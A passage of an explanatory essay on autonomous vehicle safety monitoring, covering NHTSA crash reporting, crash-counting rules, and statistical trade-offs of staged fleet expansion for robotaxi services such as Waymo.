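Federal monitoring in the United States relies mainly on crash reports. NHTSA recorded an average of 120 crashes a month involving automated systems in early 2026, compared with 85 a month in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times. Without mileage from every company, regulators can't tell how much of the increase comes from more cars and how much from more dangerous cars. A June 2025 change to the reporting form also removed the zip code, which NHTSA restored that September. IIHS president David Harkey considers the current system inadequate for continuously monitoring a large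 expansion.

Rules can also differ in which crashes they count. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) requires a system's collision rate at each level of injury, multiplied by a factor, to stay below the human rate, but excludes collisions that other people cause and the system can't prevent. The exclusion removes some local differences, such as how often drivers tailgate, but someone must judge what the system could have prevented. Waymo avoids this judgment by counting all crashes. The framework also adds monitoring in the field to detect departures from the environment the developer assumed. This may be the most useful kind of monitoring for domain shift, because a record of how often a fleet meets closed lanes or flooded roads can show within weeks, before any crash does, that the city differs from the test data.

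### The case for and against staged release

Staged release gathers evidence from the right distribution, with the city's own streets and drivers and the remote staff and depots that the service will use. Developers therefore do not have to assume, as they would with a test elsewhere, that the failure rate carries over.

But the early stages produce little of this evidence. Suppose a company starts with 100 cars that each drive 1,000 miles a week, roughly Waymo's average. If the city resembles Los Angeles and the cars perform as Waymo's do there, it takes about 4 million miles, or nine months, to show that they have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Showing the same for serious-injury crashes takes 20 million miles without one, or almost four years. In San Diego, Waymo went from its first public riders to a general opening in six weeks. It must therefore have relied mostly on evidence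 from other cities and on unpublished tests, and the local driving could only have caught large problems.

A fleet of 100 cars can reveal a large rise in crash risk fairly well. If something about the new city raised the injury crash rate to ten times Waymo's average, the 100 cars would have about nine injury crashes in three months instead of one. A fleet of 1,000 cars would provide the same evidence in nine days, after the same nine crashes. Starting small leaves more time to respond. If the company needs two weeks to notice the pattern and stop, the small fleet would have about one more injury crash in that time, compared with 13 for the large fleet.

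A small fleet may drive for a year without meeting rare conditions such as a flood or a badly marked closure. Developers can collect data on an annual event only once a year, and the size of the crowd or the fleet may have changed by the next one. Waymo has offered driverless rides in San Francisco since 2022, yet on the Fourth of July in 2026 several of its cars got stuck in holiday traffic until their batteries ran out, and someone saw another drive towards fireworks.

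The employee phase protects the public as passengers, but pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers share the road with the cars from the first day without being asked. This is a reason to do as much testing as possible beforehand with specialists on board and on closed tracks, particularly for dangers the developer can already identify.

If the cars are safer than human drivers, delaying their deployment also leaves people to suffer injuries that could have been prevented. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. Delaying a small initial fleet does little harm, though. A fleet of 100 cars would prevent less than one injury crash a month if results matched those in Los Angeles, and about three if they matched those in San Francisco. A fleet of 5,000 would prevent 50 times as many.

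On balance, it is therefore better to expand slowly while the fleet is small, especially when the next season will bring conditions the driverless cars have not driven in. A company could open in September with a few cars, keep the fleet small through the first snow, and expand after measuring how the cars performed in it.
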